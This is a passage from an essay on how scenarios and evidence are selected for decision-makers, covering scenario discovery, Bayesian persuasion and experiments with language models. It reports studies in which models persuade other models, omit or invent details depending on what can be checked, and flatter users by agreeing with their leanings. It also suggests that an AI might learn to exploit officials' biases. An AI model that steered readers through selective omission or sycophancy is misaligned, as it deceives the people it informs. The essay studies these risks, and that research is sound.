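| PRIM, the analyst's choice | 4 | 87 | 67 | 75% | 77% |
| The same box with one condition removed | 3 | 95 | 68 | 76% | 72% |
| CART, the box with the highest coverage | 2 | 84 | 54 | 61% | 64% |

The condition that the analyst removed concerned the cost of making fuel from plant fibre. A statistical test gave about a 16% probability that the condition had appeared by chance, which is too high by the usual standards. But the condition reappeared in nine of ten searches on resampled data, so another analyst could reasonably have kept it.

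The three remaining conditions describe a simple scenario in which biomass is scarce, the backup supply is expensive and demand hardly responds to price. CART used the same data, but its box has no condition on how much biomass is available, so an official who read a scenario based on that box wouldn't learn that scarcity was part of the problem.

PRIM also found no second box that met the analyst's threshold. The 21 runs of interest outside the first box were scattered among 787 runs, so no short description covered them. A briefing based on the first box would leave out nearly a quarter of the runs of interest.

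A box also fits some sets of failures badly because its sides can't slant. For example, if a barrier fails whenever sea-level rise and storm surge together exceed its height, the border between success and failure is a slanted line. Ter Horst and colleagues tested an algorithm that makes slanted cuts, but it did no better than PRIM and CART.

### Three African river basins

A set made up only of scenarios in which a policy fails is severe by design. Eker and Kwakkel point out that different policies can fail under very different conditions. Whoever decides which policy to test therefore strongly influences which futures officials see, even if a computer does the rest.

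Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues tried to reduce the first problem by combining the search for failures with the search for diversity. Their program searched a large pool of simulated scenarios for a small set that was both diverse and relevant to the policies' vulnerabilities. They applied the method to climate-resilient infrastructure in the Volta, Orange and Zambezi river basins.

Carlsen and colleagues added the selection criteria one at a time to see how each changed the set. This is useful even for analysts who don't use their software. If a very dry future enters the set only after the analyst adds the vulnerability criterion, a minister who thinks the set is too gloomy knows which decision to question. Carlsen and colleagues conclude that the combined method can make selection systematic and transparent. That seems right, but a transparent selection process can still lead a ministry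 to build the wrong dam.

### How people judged computed scenarios

Scenarios from an algorithm can be hard to understand. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) reports expert interviews and two experiments on scenario discovery. The experiments tested a version that handles slanted borders by combining several inputs into one. Users preferred the more accurate and simpler scenarios this produced, but mainly when the combined inputs were similar in kind. A mayor can picture sea-level rise plus storm surge as a height of water, but a weighted sum of sea-level rise and construction wages would mean nothing to him.

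In the interviews, experts found scenarios from qualitative methods easier to understand and most useful for working out the scope of a problem. They thought the computed scenarios contained more relevant information and were more useful for understanding and choosing between trade-offs. So the two kinds may suit different stages of a decision. Unlike the fisheries experiment, which measured what people chose, the interviews recorded opinions about usefulness.

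Newer methods optimise the whole set directly. *Scenario search* (Steinmann, Verstegen and colleagues, 2025) tested one on the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which households from two groups move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Even mild preferences can produce sharply divided neighbourhoods. The new method produced more diverse, plausible and comprehensive sets than three older methods did: clustering, generic story types, and matrices like the one behind the SRES storylines. An earlier check had found those storylines less diverse than they could have been.

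The result is encouraging but not very surprising, because the new method searches for exactly those three qualities. Someone who cared more about how a policy fails would score the methods differently. Schelling's model is also far simpler than the models behind most policy scenarios.

### Three rules applied to one pool

A small invented pool shows how much the choice of rule can matter. A city has 11 scenarios for sea-level rise by 2100: 30, 35, 40, 45, 50, 65, 70, 75, 95, 100 and 130 centimetres. It can build one of three barriers:

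- A low barrier costs $20 million. Floods then cause $2 million of damage for every centimetre of rise above 60.
- A staged barrier, which the city can raise later, costs $40 million and halves that damage.
- A high barrier costs $80 million and prevents all the damage.

Flood damage with the low barrier averages $32 million across the whole pool. The low barrier is therefore the cheapest, with a total cost of $52 million, compared with $56 million for the staged barrier and $80 million for the high one.

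The mayor will see only three scenarios and will weight them equally. Clustering by centimetres gives one typical scenario from each of three groups. The diversity rule, with w at 0.5, picks the scenarios at the two ends of the range and the one closest to its middle. The failure rule shows every scenario in which the low barrier "fails", meaning that flood damage exceeds $50 million.

| Rule | Rises shown (cm) | Low barrier | Staged barrier | High barrier | Cheapest |
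|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 40, 70, 100 | $53m | $57m | $80m | Low |
| Diversity | 30, 75, 130 | $77m | $68m | $80m | Staged |
| Failure | 95, 100, 130 | $117m | $88m | $80m | High |

The three rules are all reasonable and reproducible, yet each favours a different barrier. Clustering comes closest to the whole pool's average, which is an advantage only if that average is more meaningful than it was for the IPCC's pool.

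Writing the rule down makes these choices visible, but somebody still has to make them. The next table changes one setting at a time.

| Change | Rises now shown (cm) | Cheapest before | Cheapest after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering measures distance in flood damage, not centimetres | 65, 95 or 100, and 130 | Low | Staged |
| Clustering shows four scenarios, not three | 40, 70, 95 or 100, and 130 | Low | Staged |
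| Damage above $15 million counts as failure, not $50 million | 70, 75, 95, 100, 130 | High | Staged |
| The search looks for failures of the high barrier, not the low one | 30, 35, 40, 45, 50 | High | Low |

In the last row, the high barrier counts as a failure if it costs over $50 million more than the low one would have. This definition is fair for a city with little money, and it produces a set of scenarios in which the sea never rises enough to cause any damage.

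I chose these numbers to put the three barriers close together, so they can't show how often a change of rule would alter a real decision.

If the costs were further apart, one barrier would be the cheapest under every rule. In tests on the imaginary lake, McPhail and colleagues found that the number of scenarios usually mattered less than how they were spread. But their sets had far more than three scenarios, and adding one scenario to a set of three changes much more.

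The failure rule is meant to find a plan's weak points, so the mayor would also be misusing it if he averaged its results. He would do better to ask how likely those failures must be to justify changing plans. In the three futures where the low barrier fails, damage averages $97 million, and in the other eight it averages $7.5 million. The staged barrier becomes cheaper than the low one once the chance of a future in which the low barrier fails exceeds about 36%. The mayor may have a view on whether the chance is that high, but to calculate the 36% threshold he needs the eight futures that the failure rule left out.

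## A model of an algorithm that picks what a person sees

None of the computer methods for choosing small sets accounts for how a reader will interpret the choice. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) includes that interpretation in the calculation. In its model, an algorithm has the full file on a case, such as a job application or a patient's record, and shows a few items from it to a person, who then decides. The algorithm can't alter or invent an item, so everything the person sees is true.

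### The model and a small example

A case x is a list of features, and the algorithm may show at most k of them. The selection policy, written σ, determines which features it shows for each possible case. The reader sees those features and estimates the rest in one of two ways:

Naive: P(x | the values shown)

Sophisticated: P(x | the values shown, and the fact that σ picked these features)

P is how common each kind of case is, which the reader knows. The reader then takes the action a with the lowest expected loss, where the loss ℓ(a, x) measures how badly the action suits the true case. The designer looks for the policy with the lowest average loss over all cases:

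R(σ) = average of ℓ(a, x)

Each policy has two such averages, one for naive readers and one for sophisticated ones.

Suppose a third of houses have only a bad roof, a third have only a bad boiler and a third have neither fault. The algorithm may show a buyer at most one feature, and the buyer estimates the chance of each fault. The loss is the sum of the squared errors.

Now take a house with no faults. If the algorithm shows nothing, a naive buyer puts the chance of each fault at 1/3, for a loss of 1/9 + 1/9, or about 0.22. If it shows that the roof is sound, the buyer rules out the bad-roof houses and raises the chance of a bad boiler to 1/2. The loss rises to 0.25, so a true and relevant fact has made the buyer's estimates worse. (The numbers are from an example by Guo and Spiess; the roof and boiler are added here.)

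The best policy for naive buyers is therefore to show a fault if there is one and otherwise show nothing. Its average loss is 0.074, compared with 0.083 for a policy that always shows something. A sophisticated buyer who knows the policy does even better, because when he is shown nothing he can infer that the house has no faults.

### Why the best policy depends on the reader

A designer who expects sophisticated readers can use the choice of features as a code. Suppose the first feature is 0 or 1, the second is 0 or 101, and all four combinations are equally likely. The algorithm can show only one feature. It shows the first if their sum is odd and the second if it is even. A sophisticated reader who sees that the first feature is 1 knows that the sum is odd, so the second must be 0. The same reasoning works for every combination, so the reader never makes an error.

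A naive reader who sees the small feature guesses 50.5 for the large one and is always wrong by 50.5. The average squared error is about 1,275, compared with 0.25 if the algorithm always showed the large feature. Replacing 101 with a larger odd number widens the gap without limit. Conversely, the best policy for naive readers may not give sophisticated readers the perfect code that another policy could.

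These examples are deliberately extreme. In a less contrived example with two normally distributed features, Guo and Spiess estimate that an elaborate code reduces a sophisticated reader's loss by about 22%, from 0.36 to 0.28.

Codes are also hard to compute, because what a message means to a sophisticated reader depends on every other case that produces the same message. Changing the selection for one house therefore changes what readers infer about others. For a naive reader, the computer can handle each case separately by trying every permitted set of features, working out what the reader would conclude from each, and keeping the set with the smallest loss. With 43 features and room for at most three, there are 13,288 sets to try per case.

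The designer therefore has to decide which cases should share a message. Guo and Spiess prove that this is at least as hard as dividing points into two clusters so that the total squared distance from the points to their cluster centres is as small as possible. That problem is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to solve large versions quickly. The result holds even if the algorithm may show only one feature and every feature is yes-or-no.

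They advise designing for naive readers. That seems right for briefings too, because many people in the experiments failed to correct for selection even when they knew the rule.

### Ten features against forty-three

Guo and Spiess tried several policies on survey data for 1,521 homes around Minneapolis. A simulated naive reader estimated each home's value and its other features, such as size and number of bathrooms. The algorithm could show the reader any of 43 features but not the value. Errors in estimating the value counted for half the loss, which was scaled so that a reader who sees nothing has a loss of 1.

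| What the simulated reader sees | Loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 |
| The ten features furthest from average for that home | 0.46 |
| The same ten well-chosen features for every home | 0.39 |
| All 43 features | 0.24 |
| Ten features picked for each home to reduce the loss | 0.16 |
| As many features as reduce the loss for each home (typically 25) | 0.13 |

The reader's estimates were therefore more accurate with ten features picked for each home than with all 43. Guo and Spiess explain that weakly related features can add noise to the reader's estimate. This may be part of the reason, but the design of the test suggests a bigger one. The algorithm is given the home's value, and at each step it adds the feature that most reduces the reader's error for that home.

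When a reader sees all 43 features, the remaining loss of 0.24 comes entirely from the part of the home's value that the reader's model can't predict from them. Showing only ten of those features can lead to a lower loss because the algorithm uses the home's actual value to pick them. If a home is worth more than its features suggest, the algorithm can raise the reader's estimate by showing the large plot and leaving out the single bathroom.

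Here the selection led the reader towards the right answer. But an algorithm with a different target value could follow the same steps to lead a naive reader towards that value, as far as the true facts allowed.

Knowing the policy didn't reliably help either. With three features per home, a simulated sophisticated reader did slightly worse than the naive one on the real homes (0.26 against 0.25), but better on artificial homes generated from the reader's own model of housing (0.23 against 0.27). To correct for selection, a reader needs an accurate model of the cases as well as knowledge of the rule.

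### If the algorithm and the reader want different things

The model's most important assumption is that the designer and the reader want the same thing, meaning that both minimise the same loss. The main model also assumes that the reader knows how common each kind of case is and has no private information.

Guo and Spiess only briefly discuss designers whose aims differ from the reader's. They acknowledge that such a designer could deceive readers by not highlighting the most relevant information, though not by misstating it. They leave the full analysis to later work, but suggest that highlighting might still give reasonable results when aims partly differ, because it reveals facts without altering them.

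The example of the houses with bad roofs and boilers shows how much room that leaves. Suppose the algorithm belongs to a company that sells boiler inspections, and a buyer pays for one if he thinks there is more than a 40% chance that his boiler is bad. With no information, he puts the chance at one third, so he doesn't pay. If the company told each buyer whether his boiler was bad, a third of buyers would learn that theirs was and pay for an inspection.

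Instead, the company announces that it will always report on the roof and never on the boiler. Two thirds of buyers learn that their roof is sound, correctly put the chance of a bad boiler at 1/2, and pay. This doubles the company's sales, even though it reports only facts and every buyer knows its rule.

### Steering a reader who knows the rule

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) develops the general theory of this kind of influence. Its main example is a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to run, but must report the result in full. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works.

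The prosecutor's best investigation has two possible results, "guilty" and "innocent". It returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. If 30 out of 100 defendants are guilty, those 30 and 30 of the 70 innocent defendants get the result "guilty". A defendant with that result therefore has a 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough to convict.

| Investigation | Guilty people convicted | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts out of 100 |
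|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| One that reveals everything | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 30 | 30 | 70 |

The judge estimates the odds correctly, so her beliefs must average out to the 30% probability of guilt she started with. She believes the probability of guilt is 0.5 in 60% of cases and 0 in the other 40%, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. This average is the only limit on the prosecutor. Since the judge acquits at any probability below 0.5, he loses nothing by making some defendants look certainly innocent, and he can put everyone else exactly at the threshold. The share of convictions is then 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%.

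Because the judge knows the rule, she knows how reliable a "guilty" result is, but not which of the 60 people with that result are innocent. She reaches no more correct verdicts than she would by acquitting everyone without an investigation.

Readers who require more certainty are harder to steer. A judge who convicted only when at least 90% sure of guilt would convict at most a third of defendants (0.3 / 0.9), barely more than the 30% who are guilty. Kamenica and Gentzkow also note that the judge would benefit from even a little more information after a "guilty" result, because she is exactly on the line between the two verdicts. An official who can ask for one more model run is in a similar position.

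The kind of decision also matters. In another of their examples, a politician can set a policy anywhere on a scale and chooses the level she expects to be best for society. A lobbyist pays for a study to influence her. His ideal policy is a weighted average of what is best for society and a fixed extreme target. He does best with a study that reveals everything if what is best for society has more than half the weight, and with no study if it has less than half.

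A slanted study never beats both in this example, so steering by a known rule looks more useful for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to build a barrier, than for setting a tax rate. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if industries do gain from slanted studies, the intended audience may not be fully rational, though the sponsors may also be able to distort the results or have aims that the example doesn't capture.

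### Hidden results and suggestive wording

Unlike the prosecutor, someone who selects scenarios can often hide results. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who publicly commits to one experiment and can then secretly run more, showing only the results that help. If the reader knows how many extra experiments the sender could run, the sender can prove that nothing is missing by showing that many results. If the reader doesn't know, suspicion can make even honest-looking evidence less persuasive. This gives people who select scenarios a selfish reason to publish the size of the pool they choose from.

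However, suspicion doesn't always matter. The prosecutor's scheme would still work if the judge were suspicious, because he has nothing to gain from further evidence. After one result the judge already convicts, and after the other she is certain the defendant is innocent.

Some selectors may also describe a rule they don't follow. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), a language model explains how it selects information during the conversation, without having committed to a rule beforehand. Readers have to trust such an explanation or find a way to check it.

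*Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) adds framing to the theory. In its model, wording sets the reader's starting probability, and selected evidence then shifts it. Suppose the prosecutor's wording leads the judge to start from a 40% chance of guilt when the true figure is still 30%. He can now give the "guilty" result to two thirds of innocent defendants, and she will still think it implies a 50% chance of guilt. She convicts 77% of defendants and gets only 53% of verdicts right. This is worse than with no investigation, whereas selection alone left her no worse off.

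### Language models in persuasion games

If a language model can learn such strategies, nobody has to work them out by hand. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had models try to change another model's opinion on 475 test cases, with claims taken mostly from debates. The model being persuaded, Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B, rated each claim from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The table shows how far its rating moved towards the persuader's side on average.

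| Persuading model | One round | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |

Cheng and You also trained a model with only 3 billion parameters, rewarding it whenever it moved the reader's rating in the intended direction. Its average gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38. It also improved against readers it hadn't trained with, for example from 1.34 to 1.67 against Mistral-7B, so what it learned wasn't specific to one reader.

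The scores depend heavily on the reader. In a single round, DeepSeek-R1 moved Mistral-7B by 1.48 points but Llama-3.1-8B by only 0.23. Even the untrained small model moved Mistral-7B by 1.21, which suggests that almost any model can move it. Cheng and You had 45 people review some of the conversations, and their ratings suggested that Llama-3.1-8B's opinions had changed in reasonable directions. But the experiment didn't measure whether the arguments changed the reviewers' minds.

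These models also wrote their own arguments instead of picking from a fixed pool of facts, so the results mix the effects of selection with those of wording and perhaps false content. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) separates these more clearly. In its game, one model is given the true details of a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and chooses which to mention. A second model can check a few claims before it judges the case. The first model is penalized if a reliable check exposes a lie.

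Mahmud and colleagues ran tournaments between five models and found that models that did well as senders often did poorly as readers. Senders switched between inventing, exaggerating and omitting details depending on how easy the details were to check. An organisation that only fact-checks an AI's briefings may therefore get fewer false statements and more omissions.

Language models are also easy to sway with selected evidence. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen et al., 2026) tested this on historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Models playing the court read the evidence in thirds, starting with either the most or the least incriminating third. After reading only the most incriminating third, GPT-5 convicted in 87% of cases, compared with 22% after reading only the least incriminating third.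 For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rates were 56% and 12%.

The models were instructed to update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, as a rational judge would. Some of the gap is reasonable, since different evidence should lead to different verdicts. But a careful judge would hesitate to convict on a third of the file without knowing how that third was chosen.

Cheng and colleagues also trained small models as prosecutors. Models that practised on readers with various biases changed beliefs 2.5% to 12% more than models that practised only on rational readers. An AI trained on feedback from real officials might similarly learn to exploit those officials' particular errors, even if nobody intended it to.

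### How scenarios differ from features

The loss in Guo and Spiess's model compares the reader's conclusion with the truth. This is possible for a house, which has a real number of bathrooms and a price that someone will eventually pay. An official can check a scenario for 2070 against the output of the model that produced it, but can't check it against what will happen in 2070, and most scenarios in a pool will never come true. Without a truth to compare with, a designer can't calculate which selections mislead readers about the future, or train an algorithm to avoid them.

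Scenarios usually lack an agreed P as well. The housing survey supplied one for homes, but the climate panel's pool can't supply one for futures. Without it, it is unclear what even a sophisticated reader should conclude from the scenarios shown. The one limit on the prosecutor also no longer applies, because the judge could insist that her beliefs average out to 30% only when both of them accepted that figure.

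There is, however, a true answer to what a pool contains. The engineer's 1,000 futures can be treated as 1,000 features of a single case, each with the value "holds" or "fails". The barrier holds in 900 of them, so anyone with access to the pool can measure how far the mayor's estimate is from 900 after he has read four of the futures. This would test how well those four were selected, but it wouldn't show whether the pool lacks the storm that floods the city.

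## Language models as writers and editors of scenarios

A flood model generated the engineer's 1,000 futures, and she then picked from them. But a language model can write the scenarios, condense them and pick the few that reach the mayor, so a slant can enter at any of these steps. Most of the evidence on this comes from tasks that only resemble writing a briefing.

### What governments use AI for

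Officials now use language models widely, mainly to search, draft and summarise. The Japanese government's platform, GENAI, helps civil servants draft answers to questions from members of parliament, according to Apolitical. The Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI* describes the platform's rollout to other ministries, including the land and transport ministry. The OECD reports that one government piloted a shared assistant in eight ministries in 2025, with up to 10,000 volunteers.

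Sturdy and Dobson, two former senior civil servants, write in *Generative AI rollout in government* that the British government's use of generative AI moved from pilots to large scale in 2026. The government told Parliament, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Cabinet Office*, that people who draft legislation mostly use AI to check and criticise their drafts, and that a human drafter stays responsible. The charity Nesta has built a tool that finds and summarises evidence on policy options, and Policy Atlas and Kanders (2026), in *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?*, count 40 users at the Department of Health and Social Care. Singapore's government tests public messages on simulated citizens before publishing them, according to GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public*.

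AI use is also common among professional scenario writers. The OECD and World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025) reports a survey of 167 foresight experts in 55 countries. Two thirds used AI in their work, and 63% of those used it to develop scenarios. The experts came from three professional networks, so the survey may overstate how common AI use is outside them.

In all these cases, AI is used near the stage where someone narrows down what a minister will see, but none of the accounts describes a minister basing a decision on scenarios that an AI picked. Nesta's tool probably comes closest, because summarizing the evidence on policy options means leaving some of it out.

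Even choosing how to use a model involves judgment. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes a test in which Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle ran 63 United Nations documents through four methods of analysis. They found no technical criterion for choosing between the methods, though the choice affects which evidence a government acts on.

### A simulated crowd for emergency planners

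An AI has more influence over a scenario when it also supplies the behaviour of the people in it. In *WhatIf*, Li, Shirado and colleagues (2026) built such a system with emergency planners at an American university. It simulates 12,278 people at an outdoor graduation ceremony, and the planners try out responses to a tornado, a fire or a gunman.

Each simulated person has a personality, a group of companions and a limited view of what is nearby. When that view changes, for example after a new announcement, a small OpenAI model generates a destination, a reason for going there and sometimes a message to the group. Ordinary software then moves everyone, spreads the hazard and calculates where crowds build up. Most rounds take about a second, and a run has 150 rounds by default.

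The planner sees a live map showing the evacuation's progress, the flow through each exit and the places where people get stuck. She can add police, staff, exits or threats, reword an announcement, or return to an earlier moment and try something else. She can also click on a simulated person to read the reason the model gave and ask that person questions. Finished runs can be compared side by side.

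| Choice | Who or what makes it |
|---|---|
| Which what-ifs to run | The planner |
| Which kinds of threat and response are available | The designers |
| Where each simulated person tries to go, and why | The language model |
| How people and hazards move | Ordinary software, with settings from the designers |
| Which results appear in the summaries | The designers, after asking planners what mattered |
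| Which simulated people to look at closely | The planner |

The planners therefore control their scenarios more than a minister controls the climate panel's, but the language model supplies the behaviour that makes one plan look better than another.

Five professionals from one planning team tested the system. Their most useful discovery was that only one exit had a ramp, so people with limited mobility might have to cross the entire stadium during a shooting. The team hadn't raised this problem in its earlier exercises. Anyone can confirm it by checking the exits, so the finding doesn't depend on how well the model predicts behaviour.

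Other results did depend on the model. In the shooting scenario, the simulated crowd gathered in orderly formations instead of scattering, because companions agreed on a destination before they moved. One tester noticed this, and another complained that the simulated people gave answers that were too alike. A plan that relies on calm, coordinated groups would probably look better in this simulation than with a real crowd.

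The testers also made their own selections, inspecting simulated people only 32 times in their individual sessions. Li and colleagues found that stories about particular individuals would persuade coworkers more than statistics would. A planner who takes three such stories to a meeting has picked them from more than 12,000, and the others there can't tell whether the stories are typical.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the system leads to better plans than a discussion around a table. Li and colleagues warn against treating its results as forecasts or recommendations.

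### How the prompt changes the outbreak

In *An Infectious Disease Spread Simulation Based on Large Language Model Decision Making*, Khaokaew, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested how much a simulated result depends on the wording given to the model. They invented a flu outbreak in San Francisco and Atlanta and asked four small language models whether a person with symptoms would report the symptoms to the health authorities. They described the person by age, gender, race, education and income, and asked at least five times for every combination. Each simulated resident with symptoms then drew one of the stored answers at random.

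A plain question produced reporting rates of nearly 90%. When the prompt included what a member of the household had already decided, the rate was 55% to 65%. Versions that mentioned quarantine or the death rate produced other results. Changing the context moved a city's reporting rate by 25% to 35%.

Much of this is reasonable, because the prompts contained different facts. Real people would also be less willing to report symptoms if someone reminded them that they might have to stay at home. But somebody has to decide which facts the simulated residents know, and that decision changes how large the epidemic looks to officials. In this simulation, 52.5% of the people who come forward become recorded cases. If 1,000 people have symptoms, a reporting rate of 90% gives about 470 recorded cases and a rate of 60% gives 315. At the lower rate, the outbreak looks a third smaller even though the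 same number of people are ill.

The choice of language model explained much less of the variation than income or education did, but the median reporting rate still ranged from about 40% to 65% between models. Residents with more money and education reported more often under every prompt, and a real survey of willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine found the same pattern. The simulation is therefore better evidence about who would report symptoms than about how many people would.

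In *From Survey Personas to LLM Agents*, Torkayesh, Offermann and colleagues (2026) also varied the language of the prompt, using German or English. They used survey answers from 514 Germans to create a simulated voter for each. Over 16 rounds, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini updated each voter's support for ending sales of new combustion-engine cars, on a scale from 1 to 6. In each round, the prompt included the current level of support in the voter's state and in the country. The summaries in the prompts were either neutral or emphasised the climate.

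With German prompts, the simulated voters mostly ended up at 6, while with English prompts and neutral summaries they spread out between 4 and 6. Average support differed little unless the simulation included outside events, so an official who saw only the averages would miss the difference in spread. But someone trying to judge how divided the public is would reach different conclusions from the German and English versions.

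All the versions also drifted towards more support. The voters may have been following one another, since every prompt reported what the others thought, or the model may have been biased towards climate policy. Comparing the versions can't reveal a slant that they all share, so without a second survey of the real people, nobody can tell whether the drift was realistic.

### What summaries change

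A summary can alter a scenario even when every fact in it is right. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four language models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. Another model classed each original and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The class changed in about 22% of cases on average, ranging from 14.5% to 34.5% depending on the model and the material.

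Most of the changes counted in the 22% figure were small shifts to or from neutral, and some may have been mistakes by the model that did the classifying. Complete reversals were rare, never more than 2.2% of summaries in either direction. For a policy briefing, the most relevant result is probably that 9% to 13% of the interview summaries made a negative interview neutral. A similar change in a summary of a failed-harvest scenario could make it less alarming without changing any of the numbers. But 7% to 9% of the interview summaries made a neutral interview negative, so the models didn't consistently make the tone more positive.

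Alessa and colleagues also found that about 6% of summaries were noticeably closer to the beginning of the original than to its middle. A model condensing a report with twelve scenarios might therefore be slightly more likely to keep the ones that came first.

In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) compared language models with human editors. They collected 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, generated by 27 systems, and used three language models to judge whether each summary pushed a particular interpretation. Experts checked a sample of 320. In one example, the human summary reported that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in burgers and sausages in South Africa, while the machine summary described the country as "hit by a growing scandal".

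By this measure, human editors pushed an interpretation in about 53% of their summaries of political news, and nearly all the larger models did so more often. The larger models also often exceeded the human rate of 31% for health and science. Pastorino and Moosavi count selective emphasis and omission along with loaded wording, so their rates combine selection and framing. Both benchmarks tested models that are now several generations old, and neither used scenarios. The human figures are still useful, because a ministry that doesn't use AI gets its summaries from people, who also slant them.

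### What an AI picks from a fixed pool

The most direct evidence on selection comes from films, books and Facebook pages. For each of 1,000 people, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, had GPT-4o choose between pairs of pages the person already followed. It tended to choose the more popular page, though the effect was small. In a second study, 348 people picked 10 to 15 items from a list of 150 films, books or podcasts. A model given no information about them picked far more popular items than they did. A model given a description of the person did not do this, but its picks were less varied than those of the model without a description.

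If language models treat scenarios in the same way, they will favour familiar ones. In climate assessment, that would mean more scenarios that follow the "middle of the road" storyline, which is already dominant.

Matz and colleagues also randomly assigned people to see the 150 items in either a random order or an order that ChatGPT had chosen. The order made almost no difference to how popular or varied people's choices were, although it may still have affected which titles they chose. An AI's ranking may therefore do little harm when readers can see the whole pool and already know what they like. But an official who is given only four sea-level scenarios can't see the others, and probably has no settled preferences among them.

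None of the studies discussed here randomly assigned decision-makers to see different sets of AI-selected scenarios and then compared their decisions. For now, the best evidence on decisions comes from experiments with AI advice.

### Does slanted advice change decisions?

An AI instructed to push people's opinions in one direction can often do so. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. A conversation moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale when the model was told only to be persuasive, and by 10.6 points when it also had to supply facts and evidence. A fixed 200-word message, which is more like a briefing, moved opinions by about 7 points. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI can also be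 more persuasive than skilled human persuaders.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested one method of persuasion that relied on selection. At each turn the model drafted at least 12 replies, and a second model picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. This added 2.3 points for freely available models, but only about 0.6 for leading commercial ones. The method didn't require anyone to write a misleading reply on purpose. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so the results don't show how persuasive an AI could be if it selected only true facts.

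Advice can be one-sided without anyone intending to persuade, because language models tend to agree with the people who use them. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested how this affects 30 kinds of decision, such as investing, giving money away and supporting a public policy. Their 1,500 participants first stated which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an AI. The AI offered 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it.

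After getting the advice, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who got no advice. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the advice to drive people further apart. A version that flattered people even more brought them together less, but still didn't drive them apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect an AI to agree with them and discount its arguments accordingly, while still learning from the information. If so, they correct for slant better than most participants in the experiments on selection neglect, though their task was easier. Someone who has just told an AI that she favours a plan can guess which way the answer will lean, whereas an official who reads four scenarios may have no idea which way the selection leans. The extra flattery also had some effect, which suggests that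 people discount only as much slant as they are used to.

People can also like an AI's advice without acting on it. In a November 2026 experiment, Maier, Wong and colleagues asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity (*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, 2026). Some discussed it with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. People rated the AI as more rational and more trustworthy than the human advisers. In 87% of conversations, the AI endorsed what the person was inclined to do, while human advisers did so in 47%.

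Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice. The differences weren't statistically significant, but the data are compatible with AI advice cutting donations by as much as £10.

The AI's suggestions also changed with its audience. When Maier and colleagues asked it directly to make the decision, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversations, it suggested about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers. A model tested on its own may therefore behave quite differently when an official with known views uses it.

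A briefing can also recommend an option outright. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a theme was present. Some got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and others got tools to explore the evidence without a recommendation. Accuracy was about the same, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they said yes. Adding an explanation made this effect larger, and exploration tools didn't remove it.

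People who only explored the evidence showed no significant change, but this doesn't establish that exploration is safe. Their average moved in the same direction, by about half as much as with a plain recommendation, and the experiment was too small to rule out a real effect. Participants could also see all 16 words. An official who sees only four slanted scenarios might explore them carefully and just become more confident in the wrong conclusion.

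### How an AI differs from a committee

None of these studies compared how an AI and a committee select scenarios, so the claim that AI changes the problem is an inference. The most obvious change is that scenarios would take less work to write, because a language model could draft hundreds of short ones in a day.

A larger pool of draft scenarios gives a selector more to choose from, but the benefit soon levels off if he only wants the most favourable set. Suppose the policy's result in each draft is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 (worst) to 100 (best), and the selector shows the best four. With 10 drafts those four average about 77, with 100 about 98 and with 1,000 almost 100. The larger pool is more useful to someone who has to make the set look balanced, because it contains many more sets that cover the range and still favour the policy. The software may also delete unused drafts,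 in which case an official who asks for the full pool can't see it.

An AI could also tailor the set of scenarios to each reader. The climate panel gives every government the same summary, but a model could show the finance minister and the environment minister different futures. In the persuasion experiments, information about the person added only 0.4 points on average, so fears of perfectly targeted arguments look exaggerated. However, those experiments tailored arguments rather than scenarios, and separate sets could cause trouble even if they were no more persuasive, because the ministers might argue for some time before realising that they had read about different futures. If they knew beforehand, they could compare their sets and notice what each had left out.

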